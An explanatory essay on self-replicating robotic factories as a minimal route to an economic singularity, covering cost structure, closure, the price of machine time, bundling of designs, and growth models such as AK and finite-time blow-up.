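# Self-replicating construction robots as a minimal route to a singularity

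## What the scenario claims

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that together can make every machine in the set, as well as other products. No single robot has to copy itself. A foundry can cast parts for a lathe, the lathe can turn parts for a robot arm, and the arm can help assemble another foundry. Mathematicians and engineers have studied the idea since the 1940s, but nobody has yet built one that runs from raw materials without people.

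Some writers expect that self-replicating construction robots would have a drastic economic effect. Once robots and factories can build more robots and factories, and anything else, any product that has already been designed should cost almost nothing to build. The strongest version of the claim is that this advance would be enough for a "singularity", a break in economic growth at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, even without smarter-than-human machines or new science.

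### A bridge for the price of its drawings

A city that wants a bridge today pays engineers for the drawings and then pays much more for steel, concrete, cranes and crews. If robots dug the ore, smelted the steel, poured the piers and lifted the girders, and similar robots had built those robots, the drawings would be the only substantial cost left, because only the engineers would draw a wage.

The drawings are a fixed cost: the city pays for them once, whether it builds one bridge or a hundred. Design cost, in this sense, is the one-off cost of working out, testing and approving how to make something. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more copy of something already designed. If D is the design cost and m the marginal cost, then n copies cost

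D + n × m

and the scenario is the case in which m is close to zero. People sometimes compress this into "marginal cost equals design cost", which is loose, since a fixed cost is by definition not a marginal one. What they mean is that a new kind of thing costs its design and further copies cost next to nothing. With invented figures: if the drawings cost 5 million dollars and each bridge 10,000, the first bridge costs 5.01 million and a hundred identical ones average 60,000 apiece.

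Software already has a low marginal cost, and *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*, written by a mechanical engineer, aims for the same in hardware. It points out that mechanical goods have a high marginal cost because people have to build them, debug them and usually ship them thousands of miles.

The claim comes in weaker and stronger versions. *Another harbinger of singularity* (2005), a blog post about 3D printers, makes the weaker claim that however much the first self-copying machine costs, every later one costs only its raw materials and assembly. *These are not the droids you're looking for*, a post on the community blog Daily Kos, also removes human labor from collecting the raw materials, and suggests that a sports car might then cost hardly more than a pebble. The bridge depends on the stronger version, because if people still mine the ore, the price of steel has to cover their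 wages.

Jeff Davis made the strong claim in a 1998 e-mail exchange that costs "always originate in the labor component" of a product. He argued that a self-replicating system needs labour only to design and build its seed, the smallest first set of machines from which the factory grows. Exponential growth then spreads that one cost over everything the system ever makes. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this "sounds bogus", because the cost of land is very real. Davis also left out the cost of machine time, meaning hours of use of productive equipment. A robot working on a bridge can't build another robot at the same time, so machine time has a price for as long as the equipment is scarce.

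### Three meanings of "singularity"

Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a jump from one steady growth rate to a much faster one. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years among farmers, and that world output has doubled about every 15 years under industry. Each change multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time (the time in which output, or the stock of machines, doubles) from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson writes "from a week to a month", which is shorter than his factors give.

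Researchers on AI and growth often use explosive growth as a standard, which is weaker than a singularity. It means growth about ten times faster than in recent decades. A common benchmark is 30 per cent a year, the figure in a 2021 analysis by Tom Davidson that *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) discusses. At that rate, output doubles in a little over two and a half years. This would still be ordinary exponential growth, with a constant rate and a finite output at every date.

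Finite-time blow-up is growth whose rate rises so fast that output becomes infinite on a definite date. Suppose an economy doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The intervals add up to four years, so output in the model becomes infinite by then. No real economy can do that, so the result mostly shows that the model must fail before that date.

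Other people use "singularity" to mean a future nobody can predict. *The Singularity* (John Payne, 2014) reprints a passage in which the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge expects "a throwing away of all the previous rules" and a runaway change beyond any hope of control.

Robots that build robots best fit the idea of a singularity as a jump in the growth rate. If each generation of machines takes as long to copy as the one before, growth is exponential at a new rate. A blow-up would require more, such as each generation copying itself faster than the last. A world full of bridges, houses and trains that people already know how to design is in some ways easy to picture.

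### What makes the route minimal

The best-known route to a singularity is an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself, so the first one would be the last invention people need to make. In the robot scenario, construction accelerates, while design may stay as slow as it is now.

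The minimal route relies on self-replication alone, without smarter-than-human intelligence or nanoscale production. In *Building the everything machine*, the futurist Michael Anissimov combines all three and finds it difficult to put any limit on the speed of change. The minimal route needs a great deal of new engineering but no new science. *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots* bases its proposal on existing technology, and *Self replication changes* argues that efficient self-replicating machinery does not need nanotechnology. Neither presents a working machine, so these claims are confident opinions.

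Payne considers self-replicating robotic factories a "much stronger candidate" for a robotic singularity than AI, while Hanson thinks nearly the opposite. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10 per cent of US output. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction were each a small share too, whereas wages took about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. Hanson reasoned that transforming one small sector could not lift the growth of the whole economy, so he looked for an innovation that would replace human labour in general, and settled on computer emulations of human brains.

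Hanson's objection is a good one against cheaper factories alone. It is weaker against robots that also dig, haul, build and repair, because they would enter most of the small sectors at once, but it still applies fully to all non-physical work, such as design, management and law. Hanson does not require superintelligence either, since he thinks machines that do most important mental tasks as well as people do would be enough. The disagreement is over whether competent manual labour is enough or growth also requires competent mental labour. Even the "minimal" route requires a good deal of AI, since a robot needs it to fix a jammed conveyor unaided.

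### Where the idea came from

The mathematician John von Neumann observed that an ordinary machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's survey of the field. If this were true of all machines, each generation of machines built by other machines would be simpler than the last. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, summarised in *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), von Neumann described an imaginary factory, in a room full of parts, that could avoid this decline. Inside the factory, a "universal constructor" turns instructions into assembly steps. With the right instructions, it can build any machine in the factory, including itself. Another device copies the instructions for the offspring to use.

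Von Neumann showed that a machine can, in principle, build another as complex as itself. He assumed a supply of finished parts, so he left open whether self-replication would be economical. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants" that would build copies of themselves from air, water and soil and be harvested for their components.

The physicist Theodore Taylor described the other half of the scenario, general manufacture, in 1978. His "Santa Claus machine" would scoop up rock, gather sunlight and make washing machines, cars or starships on request, "as long as somebody knows how to make it", so someone would still have to work out how to make each product. In 1980, a NASA summer study combined self-copying and general manufacture in a plan for a lunar factory. A few years later, in *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler coined "clanking replicator"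 for self-copying machinery of ordinary size, to distinguish it from the molecular assemblers that interested him more.

Most of this work concerned space or nanotechnology and treated economics as secondary. Merkle was an exception. *Self-Replicating Machines in Continuous Space with Virtual Physics* reports his argument that self-replication is an effective way to manufacture goods at very low cost. *Artificial life* (2021) later used the term "maker-replicator" for machines that produce other goods as they copy themselves, as self-replicating factories would have to do to supply a city with things like bridges.

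### What would have to be true

For cheap copies to turn into a jump in growth, six conditions have to hold at once.

The machines must run without people. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an engineer proposes the "Autofac", a metal shed about a metre on each side, full of robot arms and machine tools. He says the key part that earlier designs lacked is the AI that runs it. He allows it to ask people for help, but says that as the number of Autofacs grows exponentially, the help each one gets has to shrink exponentially. Otherwise the supply of helpers limits how fast the machines can multiply. One commenter's former employer had tried for more than a decade to automate its production fully. Its machining cells often ran untouched for six hours or more, but some still needed frequent attention. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the robots' need for human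 upkeep and thin margins are suggested as reasons why a company with working robots had not spread everywhere after six years.

The scenario requires a factory to have high enough closure, which is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and control that it can supply itself. A closure figure means little unless it is clear whether it counts mass, types of part or value. The Autofac's designer, for example, believes that he can make the machine tools with only 2 per cent of their weight in anything other than steel and lubricant, but he concedes that this remainder, which engineers call "vitamins" and which includes the electronics, is worth far more per kilogram. He also buys in the steel as castings. Imports grow with the factory system, so after ten doublings it needs about a thousand times as many imported chips as at the start, and somebody outside has to make them.

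Closing the gap completely may be the wrong aim. Nick Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, warns that trying to make the last 1 per cent in-house might open more gaps than it closes, since each new process has its own requirements. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) suggests starting with a simpler system that cannot copy itself and having each generation build something more advanced until closure is full. Another approach is to treat the whole economy as the factory. The Autofac's designer starts there, writing that the smallest system that can physically reproduce itself is "the entire economy". Governments already publish the input-output tables needed to study the economy in this way, which record what each industry buys from every other.

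Copying must be fast, but closure slows it. Szabo expects flexible tools such as 3D printers to increase closure but make replication slower or less efficient. A critic of the Autofac raises the same objection to replacing plastics and carbide cutting tools with plain steel, since specialists chose the original materials for being cheaper overall. Machines also wear out. If a machine takes a time T to build another and lasts on average for a time L, in the simplest model the stock grows at a rate of 1/T − 1/L, so it shrinks when L is shorter than T. *Self replication changes* suggests one day for T and eight days for L as a plausible target, in which case wear reduces growth by only an eighth. The corresponding limit for a whole economy is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth possible with given production methods if people reinvest all output. In 1998 Hanson dismissed a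 pace of once "every twenty years" as "pretty uninteresting", which is reasonable because the existing economy doubles in about 15.

The scenario requires enough ore, energy and land. Payne acknowledges "unavoidable resource limitations" but doesn't elaborate. *Self replication changes* says that machines able to make solar cells with a decent energy return would remove energy as a serious limit, leaving land, labour and knowledge as the remaining limits. Abundant machines would also make land more valuable. Make's *Retrospect* (2009) describes an early form of this, in which machines become cheaper relative to space and people as other machines do more of the work of making them.

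Design must be cheap, or people must be able to reuse each design many times. *Rapid Construction Techniques* describes how builders in the early 1980s put up a house in three hours, after professionals from all the trades had spent months designing it and planning the work. With m near zero, those months account for nearly the whole cost. That cost hardly matters when it is spread over ten thousand identical houses, but a bridge has to suit its own river and ground, so some of the design work must be redone for each one.

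Finally, owners must choose to reinvest, and governments must let them build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that robots could earn enough to double their number in about six months if all the returns went into more robots. If owners spent half the returns on other things, doubling would take about a year. Outside investors may also hesitate. *NPV cost benefit analysis of self replication* argues that exponentially growing revenue can offset the discount investors apply to distant income, but still expects such a venture to have trouble attracting capital. Even a willing owner with money needs a site, a mining permit and a grid connection, and how quickly officials grant these does not depend on how fast robots can copy themselves.

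## What an extra copy costs when robots build robots

Robots that build a bridge still use up steel and electricity, tie up machinery for months and occupy a strip of riverbank. These four items make up the marginal cost. With the design cost D shared among n copies, each bridge costs

materials + energy + machine time + land + D/n

Wages have no term of their own, because in the scenario nobody works on the copies. Today they are part of every term.

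Whether a copy costs "almost nothing" depends on what its price is compared with. Hanson (1996), in *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, objected to the phrase "effectively zero price" because all prices are relative, and said people should specify which price would be much lower than which other price. A house could be very cheap relative to human labor and still be expensive relative to land.

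### How much of the price is design

Suppose a design costs $1 million. The table gives its share of the price for two costs of making a copy, with invented figures.

| Cost of making one copy | Number of copies | Design cost per copy | Total per copy | Share of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | 91% |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 | 1% |
| $1,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 99.9% |
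| $1,000 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 50% |

Suppose a structure costs $1 million to design and $100,000 per copy to build. If robots cut the cost of building each copy by 99 per cent, to $1,000, the price of a one-off falls by only 9 per cent. In a run of a thousand, the price of each unit falls by 98 per cent, because the design cost is spread across all the copies. Robots would therefore reduce the price of a standard house by a much larger percentage than the price of a one-off bridge.

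### Taking wages out of the whole supply chain

*Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots* proposes a robot arm that assembles copies of itself from parts ordered online. The paper states that existing arms sell for about twice the cost of their components, and that engineering, assembly and shipping account for the difference. An arm that assembled itself for free could therefore cut the price by at most half. The other half pays for motors, cameras and sheet metal, and much of that money goes to workers in other factories.

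To go further, robots have to replace the people who make the parts, the people who make the materials for the parts, and so on back to the mine. An invented economy shows how much difference this makes. Suppose every firm divides each dollar of its sales in the same way:

- 42 cents for wages
- 50 cents for goods from other firms, including replacements for worn-out machines
- 5 cents for land and ore
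- 3 cents as a return to the owners of its machines

Removing the last firm's wages saves 42 cents. But its suppliers also spend 42 per cent of their 50 cents on wages, which adds 21 cents, and their own suppliers' wages add another 10.5. The series 42 + 21 + 10.5 + … adds up to 84 cents, twice what the last firm pays its own staff. By the same reasoning, 10 cents of the original dollar go to the owners of land and ore, and 6 cents to the owners of machines.

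Economists trace prices through whole economies in much the same way. Nakano and Nishimura (2025), in *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation*, treat labour as the only input that no industry produces, so every price in their model ultimately consists of wages. They find that if firms can easily replace one input with another, a finite rise in productivity can drive prices to zero. With the values they plot for two industries that buy from each other, prices reach zero once both produce two-thirds more from the same inputs. They caution that the result assumes firms can replace workers with each other's products without limit. Their model also leaves out land, ore and the return on machines, which are the costs that remain after robots have replaced the workers.

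In practice, removing labour from the supply chain would be gradual. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* measures progress towards self-replicating production by the share of value that capital, rather than labour, adds "all the way down the supply chain".

Land is the hardest remaining cost to remove, because robots can't make more of it. In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, Freitas (2006) imagines very cheap solar panels on vacant rural land at $500 an acre, generating electricity for about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour when the usual price was 10 cents. One acre would yield about 4.4 million kilowatt-hours in ten years, worth $440,000 at the usual price, so owners would stop selling such land for $500 an acre. Freitas expects rising land values or protective tariffs to close much of the gap between the two electricity prices.

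That seems too pessimistic for electricity in the long run. Vacant land is plentiful, and as more owners covered theirs with panels, competition would push down both the price of power and the rents. The argument works better for a rich body of ore or a plot in a city centre. Freitas suggests, for example, that if houses become cheaper to build, people may use the savings to outbid each other for the sites.

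### Merkle's comparison with wood and wheat

Merkle compares factories with farms to argue that goods could be manufactured cheaply. A tree builds its own leaves, roots and trunk from a seed, so nobody has to pay a factory to make each tree. If machines could do the same, their products should also sell at farm prices.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* predicts that self-replication will lower the manufacturing cost of most products to that of wood and wheat, or less. A computer memory made with molecular precision, for example, might eventually cost between $1 and $1,000 per kilogram. Once the technology is mature, materials would account for most of the production cost, and suitable ones such as propane cost about 10 to 50 cents per kilogram when the book was written. The estimate excludes development, distribution and any costs the law imposes on manufacturers.

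The estimate excludes development cost, the D in the cost equation, so it covers only marginal cost. The farm comparison does not show that goods would be free, since a wheat farmer gets seed very cheaply but still pays for land, fertiliser, fuel and a tractor. A price per kilogram that would greatly reduce the cost of computers would do little to reduce the cost of bridges, because concrete already costs much less than a dollar per kilogram. Any large saving on a bridge has to come from making, moving and placing its materials more cheaply.

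Freitas made a fuller cost estimate for a household "nanofactory", a machine that would build consumer goods from a gas such as propane or acetylene. The household pays $4,400 for it and runs it half the time for ten years. At a kilogram an hour, it makes 44,000 kilograms of goods, so the purchase price adds 10 cents to each kilogram. Gas adds 70 cents, and taxes, licences and finance add about 20 cents, bringing the total to a dollar. For comparison, Freitas puts bread and meat at $3 to $5 per kilogram, a good pair of shoes at $100 and a good laptop at $1,000.

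Nobody has built such a machine, and the minimal route to a singularity doesn't assume one. The cost estimate is still useful, because Freitas traces its effect on the American economy of 2005, in which services took 58 per cent of consumer spending. He assumes that over 20 years durable goods become a hundred times cheaper and other goods five times cheaper, while the price of services keeps rising by 4 per cent a year. By the end, services take 95.5 per cent of spending and durable goods 0.1 per cent. Consumer prices as a whole still rise during those years, but by 1.4 per cent a year instead of 4. Freitas adds that robots might also take over most services, in which case the price of services would fall along with the price of robots.

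### The price of machine time

While machines are scarce, every hour a machine spends making a chair is an hour it can't spend making more machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by the physicist Damon Binder, the economy that grows as fast as possible invests nothing in making consumer goods.

The yearly charge for using a machine is its price multiplied by the sum of the depreciation rate and the required return. The depreciation rate is the fraction of the machine that wears out in a year, and the required return is the rate the owner could earn by investing the same money elsewhere. With depreciation of 8 per cent and a required return of 5 per cent, the charge is 13 per cent of the price, or $13,000 a year for a $100,000 machine.

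Self-replication raises the required return. If the owner can use the machine to build more machines and have 60 per cent more of them after a year, they won't rent it out for less than the value of the growth they would give up. The charge rises to 68 per cent, or $68,000. A 60 per cent return isn't an extravagant assumption, since Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

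An owner who lends one machine to a furniture maker for a year gives up 0.68 of a new machine. After nine more years of growth at 60 per cent a year, that 0.68 would have become about 47 machines.

It would be wrong to stop at $68,000, though, because the machine would no longer cost $100,000. Robots would be building it without wages, and all its parts as well. The invented economy of identical firms can take account of both changes. Its firms paid 3 cents per dollar of sales as a 5 per cent return, so their machines must have been worth 60 cents. Let p be the new price of all goods, machines included, with the old price as 1, and let r be the required return. Without wages, and with payments for land and ore unchanged,

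p = 0.05 + 0.50p + 0.60rp

which gives

p = 0.05 / (0.50 − 0.60r)

| | Human workers | Robots, during fast growth | Robots, after growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required return | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Price of goods and machines | 100 | 36 | 11 |
| Yearly charge, share of the machine's price | 13% | 68% | 13% |
| Yearly charge for a machine that used to cost $100,000 | $13,000 | $24,300 | $1,400 |

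During fast growth, an hour of machine time costs nearly twice as much as it did with human workers, even though the machine itself costs just over a third as much. Goods are still cheaper, because the saving on wages outweighs the extra cost of machine time. They cost 36 per cent of their old price, compared with 11 per cent if the return were 5 per cent.

The answer is sensitive to the return. At a return of 75 per cent, the formula gives goods exactly their old price. If land were free, this economy could grow by at most 83 per cent a year. When the return is close to that limit, machine time is so valuable that land is worth almost nothing by comparison, so goods are expensive relative to land.

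If wages kept pace with land rents, an hour's pay would buy 2.8 times as much during the growth and 9.4 times as much afterwards. But wages might not keep pace. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically and lower labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall. People with no paid work and no machines to rent out would gain nothing from goods becoming cheaper relative to wages.

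High returns also make durability less valuable. At a 5 per cent return, a bridge that lasts ten years is worth 39 per cent as much as one that gives the same service for ever. At 60 per cent it is worth 99 per cent as much, because income more than ten years away has almost no value today. This is one reason to expect cheap, disposable infrastructure in a fast-growing economy, which Binder discusses in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*. Dercuano, the collection of notes that includes *Self replication changes*, makes a similar point about tools. A bicycle chain breaker that snaps on its fourth use is good enough if the cyclist can make another on the spot and recycle the pieces. A city might accept this reasoning for a footbridge but would probably hesitate to apply it to a railway viaduct.

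### How long machine time stays expensive

Expensive machine time matters less if the expensive period is short. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, worked out when machines should stop copying themselves and start on the product. Suppose a machine needs one generation to make a copy, and the job is as much work as making J machines. After k generations there are 2^k machines, and together they need J/2^k generations to do the job. The total time is

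k + J/2^k

and it is shortest when 2^k is about 0.69J (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). So the machines should switch to the job when making all of them has taken 69 per cent as much work as the job itself will take.

A generation is the time a machine takes to copy itself. A job that would take one machine 1,000 generations takes 11 if the machines copy themselves for nine generations and then work on the job for about two. A job 1,000 times larger takes 21. In Hall's example, a molecular robot arm that copies itself in 28 hours has to build a much more complex factory. One arm would need over 600 years. If the arms first copy themselves for 17 generations, 131,072 of them can finish the factory in another 42 hours, and the whole project takes three weeks. Hall assumes that materials, energy and instructions reach every arm on time.

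Faster copying raises the price of machine time but shortens the period for which it stays high. Freitas's nanofactory weighs 10 kilograms and makes a kilogram an hour, so it could make its own weight in ten hours. If it could also copy itself, 30 doublings would produce a billion nanofactories in 12 and a half days. During that time, each one would be more valuable making copies than making goods such as shoes. Soon afterwards, most would have no better use than making such goods. By contrast, at 60 per cent growth a year, a hundredfold increase in machines takes about ten years.

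A decade of expensive machine time would be tolerable for most purposes, especially since goods would already be cheaper than they were with human workers. This is the best reply to the difficulty, but it works only if demand is limited. Hall's rule applies to a single job of known size. If cheaper goods lead people to want larger houses and then private spacecraft, the job grows while the machines are copying themselves, and the time to stop copying keeps getting later.

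Hanson (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, observed that people who expect goods to cost little more than their raw materials are assuming that the machines stand idle most of the time, as personal computers do. An ordinary factory with spare capacity can also make one more item very cheaply, but owners usually run factories near capacity. A reply in the same discussion argued that it was reasonable to expect spare capacity and rejected any generalisation from today's manufacturing.

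The two positions fit different periods. During fast growth, an idle machine costs its owner 68 per cent of its price every year, so few owners would leave one idle by choice. Once growth has slowed, the annual cost is 13 per cent of a much lower price, and a household might well keep a machine for occasional use. Dercuano expects people to stop counting machinery as wealth, just as a brewery doesn't measure its wealth by the yeast it has on hand. That is plausible for the later period, but when there are too few machines to meet demand, owners would still count them as wealth.

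### Selling goods that cost little to copy

Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* describes five possible futures for manufacturing, each of which adds an assumption to the one before. In the first, manufacturers learn to place atoms precisely. In the second, general-purpose plants displace most specialised ones, as general computers displaced most special-purpose signal processors. In the third, small plants in or near people's homes make most goods with hardly any human help. In the fourth, these plants are so fast and cheap that they usually stand idle, and in the fifth, a plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

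Design becomes the main cost in the fourth scenario, before any plant copies itself. With small local plants, people have stopped paying for most transport and production labour, but each item's price still has to cover energy, inputs, waste disposal, plant rental, marketing and regulation. Spare capacity then makes plant rental very cheap, and the fixed costs of design, marketing and regulation usually outweigh everything else, as they do for software and music. Hanson rightly includes more costs than the cost equation does, because free machinery wouldn't eliminate the need for waste disposal or marketing.

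A low cost of copying doesn't guarantee a low price. Hanson expects sellers to offer a few "lifestyle packages", each giving access to a wide range of designs for clothes, furniture, food and cars, and each costing most of a consumer's income. In an invented example, one customer values a year's furniture designs at $800 and clothing designs at $200, and another values them the other way round. Selling each set separately for $800 brings in $1,600, while selling both together for $1,000 brings in $2,000, because each customer values the pair at $1,000. Bundling works when copies cost little and the same people don't value everything highly. In *Nanotech*, Hanson called such complex pricing the "big impact" he could foresee, since physical capital for manufacturing earned only about 3.5 per cent of US income.

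In Freitas's scenario, the manufacturer charges $4,400 for a nanofactory that might cost $10 to produce. He also assumes that manufacturers and governments would prevent nanofactories from making more nanofactories, because few people would buy a second one if the first could make it. Such a ban would keep the machines scarce long after the technical reason for scarcity was gone, though competition could weaken it. Hanson expects hobbyists to design goods for home plants as they once wrote programs for home computers, and both open and stolen designs to circulate. The price of a robot-built house may therefore depend on who owns the plans and whether anyone else may use them.

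### Whether the robots have to copy themselves

A commenter on *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots* objected that self-replication "isn't critical" because what matters is a low marginal cost of making robots, and self-replication is only one way to achieve it. Hanson likewise treats self-replication as one possible route to spare capacity. He had added that self-copying plants might be much harder to design and build than ordinary general-purpose ones. Ordinary plants might already be so common by the time the first self-copying plant appeared that it would make little difference.

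*Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots* argues that self-replication is special because it "decouples output from human labor". Much of the cost of an automated factory is the human labor of setting it up, and robots that build the factory remove that labor too.

Another commenter compared the proposal with 3D printers, which haven't displaced mass-produced plastic goods because specialised equipment is much cheaper at large scale. The author replied that printers are the better choice for small production runs, but conceded that in conventional situations ordinary equipment would make the same goods more cheaply. Self-replication would be better where demand often changes suddenly, where shipping is expensive or impossible (as on Mars), where machines keep getting damaged, or where raw materials are plentiful enough for exponential growth.

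A third commenter imagined a self-replicating robot and improved the design step by step. Some robots specialise in mining and others in refining or power. Most become much larger, for efficiency. Some specialise in transport, so that the mines can be near good ore. Finally, humans replace some of the robots, because that speeds up the copying. The result is "what we're doing now", an economy that copies itself at a few per cent a year.

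Hall supports the steps about specialisation. Adding a second, identical arm to a replicator doubles its speed but also doubles what it has to copy, so it multiplies no faster. Specialised units that are simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm raise the growth rate if they all stay busy.

These objections count against a single robot that does everything, but not against a self-replicating factory, which can include a huge specialised motor plant as long as other machines in the set can build that plant. The last step, in which humans replace robots, is the one that matters for growth, because it makes the system's growth depend on the number of people. That step makes sense only while people do some of the work better or more cheaply than machines.

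The RepRap, a hobbyist's 3D printer, takes more than nine hours of careful human work to assemble. Suppose a construction robot needs ten hours of human work, counting the entire supply chain. A billion robots a year would then occupy 5 million full-time workers, which is easily manageable, and would be enough for a large one-off fall in the cost of bridges and houses. A hundred billion a year would occupy 500 million workers. Output can therefore keep multiplying only if the hours of human work per robot keep falling, the same condition that the Autofac's designer set for human help.

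## What growth theory says about capital that copies itself

A builder with a digger moves far more earth than a builder with a shovel. Giving the same builder a second digger adds much less, because nobody is free to drive it. Economists call this diminishing returns. Self-copying machines could avoid it because they would operate themselves.

### Why adding machines stops working

The standard model of an economy's output is

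Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output per year, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is the number of workers, and A is productivity, meaning how much people get out of given amounts of both. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly output responds to capital. In rich countries it is about a third. Doubling the machines without adding workers then raises output by only 26 per cent, and doubling output takes eight times as many machines.

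But wear grows in proportion to the number of machines. If people invest a share s of output Y, and a fraction δ of the capital K wears out each year, the capital stock changes by sY − δK a year. Eight times as many machines bring twice the investment but eight times the wear, so eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital. With s at 20 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, this happens when the capital is worth four years of output.

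From then on, output per worker grows only if productivity does. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, gives the long-run growth rate as g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of productivity, A. When α is a third, productivity growth of 1 per cent a year produces output growth of 1.5 per cent. Automation raises α, and when α reaches 0.95, the same productivity growth produces output growth of 20 per cent. The formula no longer applies at α = 1, because it would divide by zero. Output is then proportional to capital and can grow without any improvement in productivity.

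### When machines can replace workers

Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case, in which a machine can do anything a worker can, as

Y = AK + BL

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of capital working alone, and B is the yearly output of one worker. If the output consists of more machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Since K can grow while L stays the same, the workers' part of output becomes negligible, which leaves Y = AK.

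Capital now changes by sAK − δK a year, so it grows at the rate sA − δ. After t years a starting stock K₀ has become

K = K₀ × e^((sA − δ)t)

This is the AK model. Its growth rate doesn't depend on K, so the millionth machine adds as much output as the first.

The rate can be high or low. In the table, δ is 5 per cent and A takes two values. The lower value, 1/3, fits an economy like today's, where capital is worth about three years of output, if the robots that replace its workers add little to the capital stock.

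| Share of output reinvested | Growth rate if A = 1/3 | Doubling time | Growth rate if A = 1 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 42 years | 15% | 4.6 years |
| 50% | 11.7% | 6 years | 45% | 18 months |
| 100% | 28.3% | 2.4 years | 95% | 9 months |

Self-copying removes the ceiling on growth but doesn't by itself make growth fast. With today's output per unit of capital and a saving rate of 20 per cent, an economy of self-copying machines would grow more slowly than the present one. If output per unit of capital (A) is 1/3, reinvesting everything gives a growth rate of 28.3 per cent, which compounds to 33 per cent over a year and just passes the usual benchmark for explosive growth. The production accounts in *The AI Industrial Explosion* imply a faster rate of about 60 per cent with full reinvestment, because an economy that grows as fast as possible makes mostly machinery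 and buildings.

Owners would have a reason to reinvest more than they do now. Binder points out that building more factories today is of little use without workers to staff them. Trammell and Korinek are less sure that saving would rise, since rising interest rates could increase or reduce it, but they note that people who live off capital currently save more than people who live off wages.

Growth in the AK model can be explosive, but it can't blow up, because its rate stays constant.

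Robots might also replace workers in making machines and buildings but not in services. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which capital grows as in the AK model, while consumer goods still need people and capital keeps its old exponent α in producing them. Consumption then grows at α times the rate of capital, so if capital grows at 60 per cent and α is a third, consumption grows at 20 per cent. That result depends on a convenient assumption about how well machines substitute for people in consumer industries. If they are poor substitutes, a country could double its stock of robots and bridges every year while services such as nursing and haircuts stayed at roughly the same level.

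### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

A blow-up requires the growth rate to rise as capital accumulates. Suppose the rate starts at g₀ and is proportional to K^ε, where ε is a positive number. Then

K = K₀ × (1 − εg₀t)^(−1/ε)

and K becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = 1/(εg₀). If ε is 1/3, capital has to grow eightfold for its growth rate to double, which sounds mild. But with a starting rate of 60 per cent a year, the blow-up comes after 1/(1/3 × 0.6) = 5 years.

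| Years | Capital at a constant 60% | Capital with ε = 1/3 | Growth rate with ε = 1/3 | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 14 months |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 100% | 8 months |
| 4 | 11 | 125 | 300% | 12 weeks |
| 4.5 | 15 | 1,000 | 600% | 6 weeks |
| 4.9 | 19 | 125,000 | 3,000% | 8 days |
| 5 | 20 | infinite | infinite | zero |

Construction could not keep to this timetable. The growth rate is sA − δ and s can't exceed 1, so an infinite rate would need machines that each build infinitely many machines a year. Ordinary concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, so a factory with concrete foundations is unlikely to double every eight days. If the doubling time can't fall below three months, the economy in the table would reach that limit just before the end of the fourth year, with about a hundred times its original capital, and would then grow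 exponentially. A shortage of land or difficulty getting rid of waste heat might stop it earlier.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies the same mathematics to AI capability. It proves that capability blows up if its yearly gain rises more than proportionally with its level, and that limits on electric power, cooling or data transfer can prevent this.

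### Automating production and automating research

The growth rate rises with K only if a larger stock of machines makes each machine more productive. Practice in building the machines could have this effect somewhat. Most growth models attribute it to research, because a richer economy can pay for more of it.

In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, the growth rate of A is proportional to

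A^(−β) × R^λ

where R is the amount of research. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much a larger research effort speeds progress up. If machines do the research, and its budget keeps pace with output, growth blows up when

α + λ/β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive the same condition in different notation. They put λ/β at about 0.32 for the American economy, based on a study that compared growth in research staff with growth in productivity.

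| Who does production | Who does research | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Nobody | Exponential growth at sA − δ |
| Machines | People, raising A by a steady 1% a year | The growth rate keeps rising, but output is finite on every date |
| People and machines, as today | Machines | 0.33 + 0.32 = 0.65, so no blow-up |
| Machines, with 5% of income going to land | Machines | 0.95 + 0.32 = 1.27, so growth blows up |

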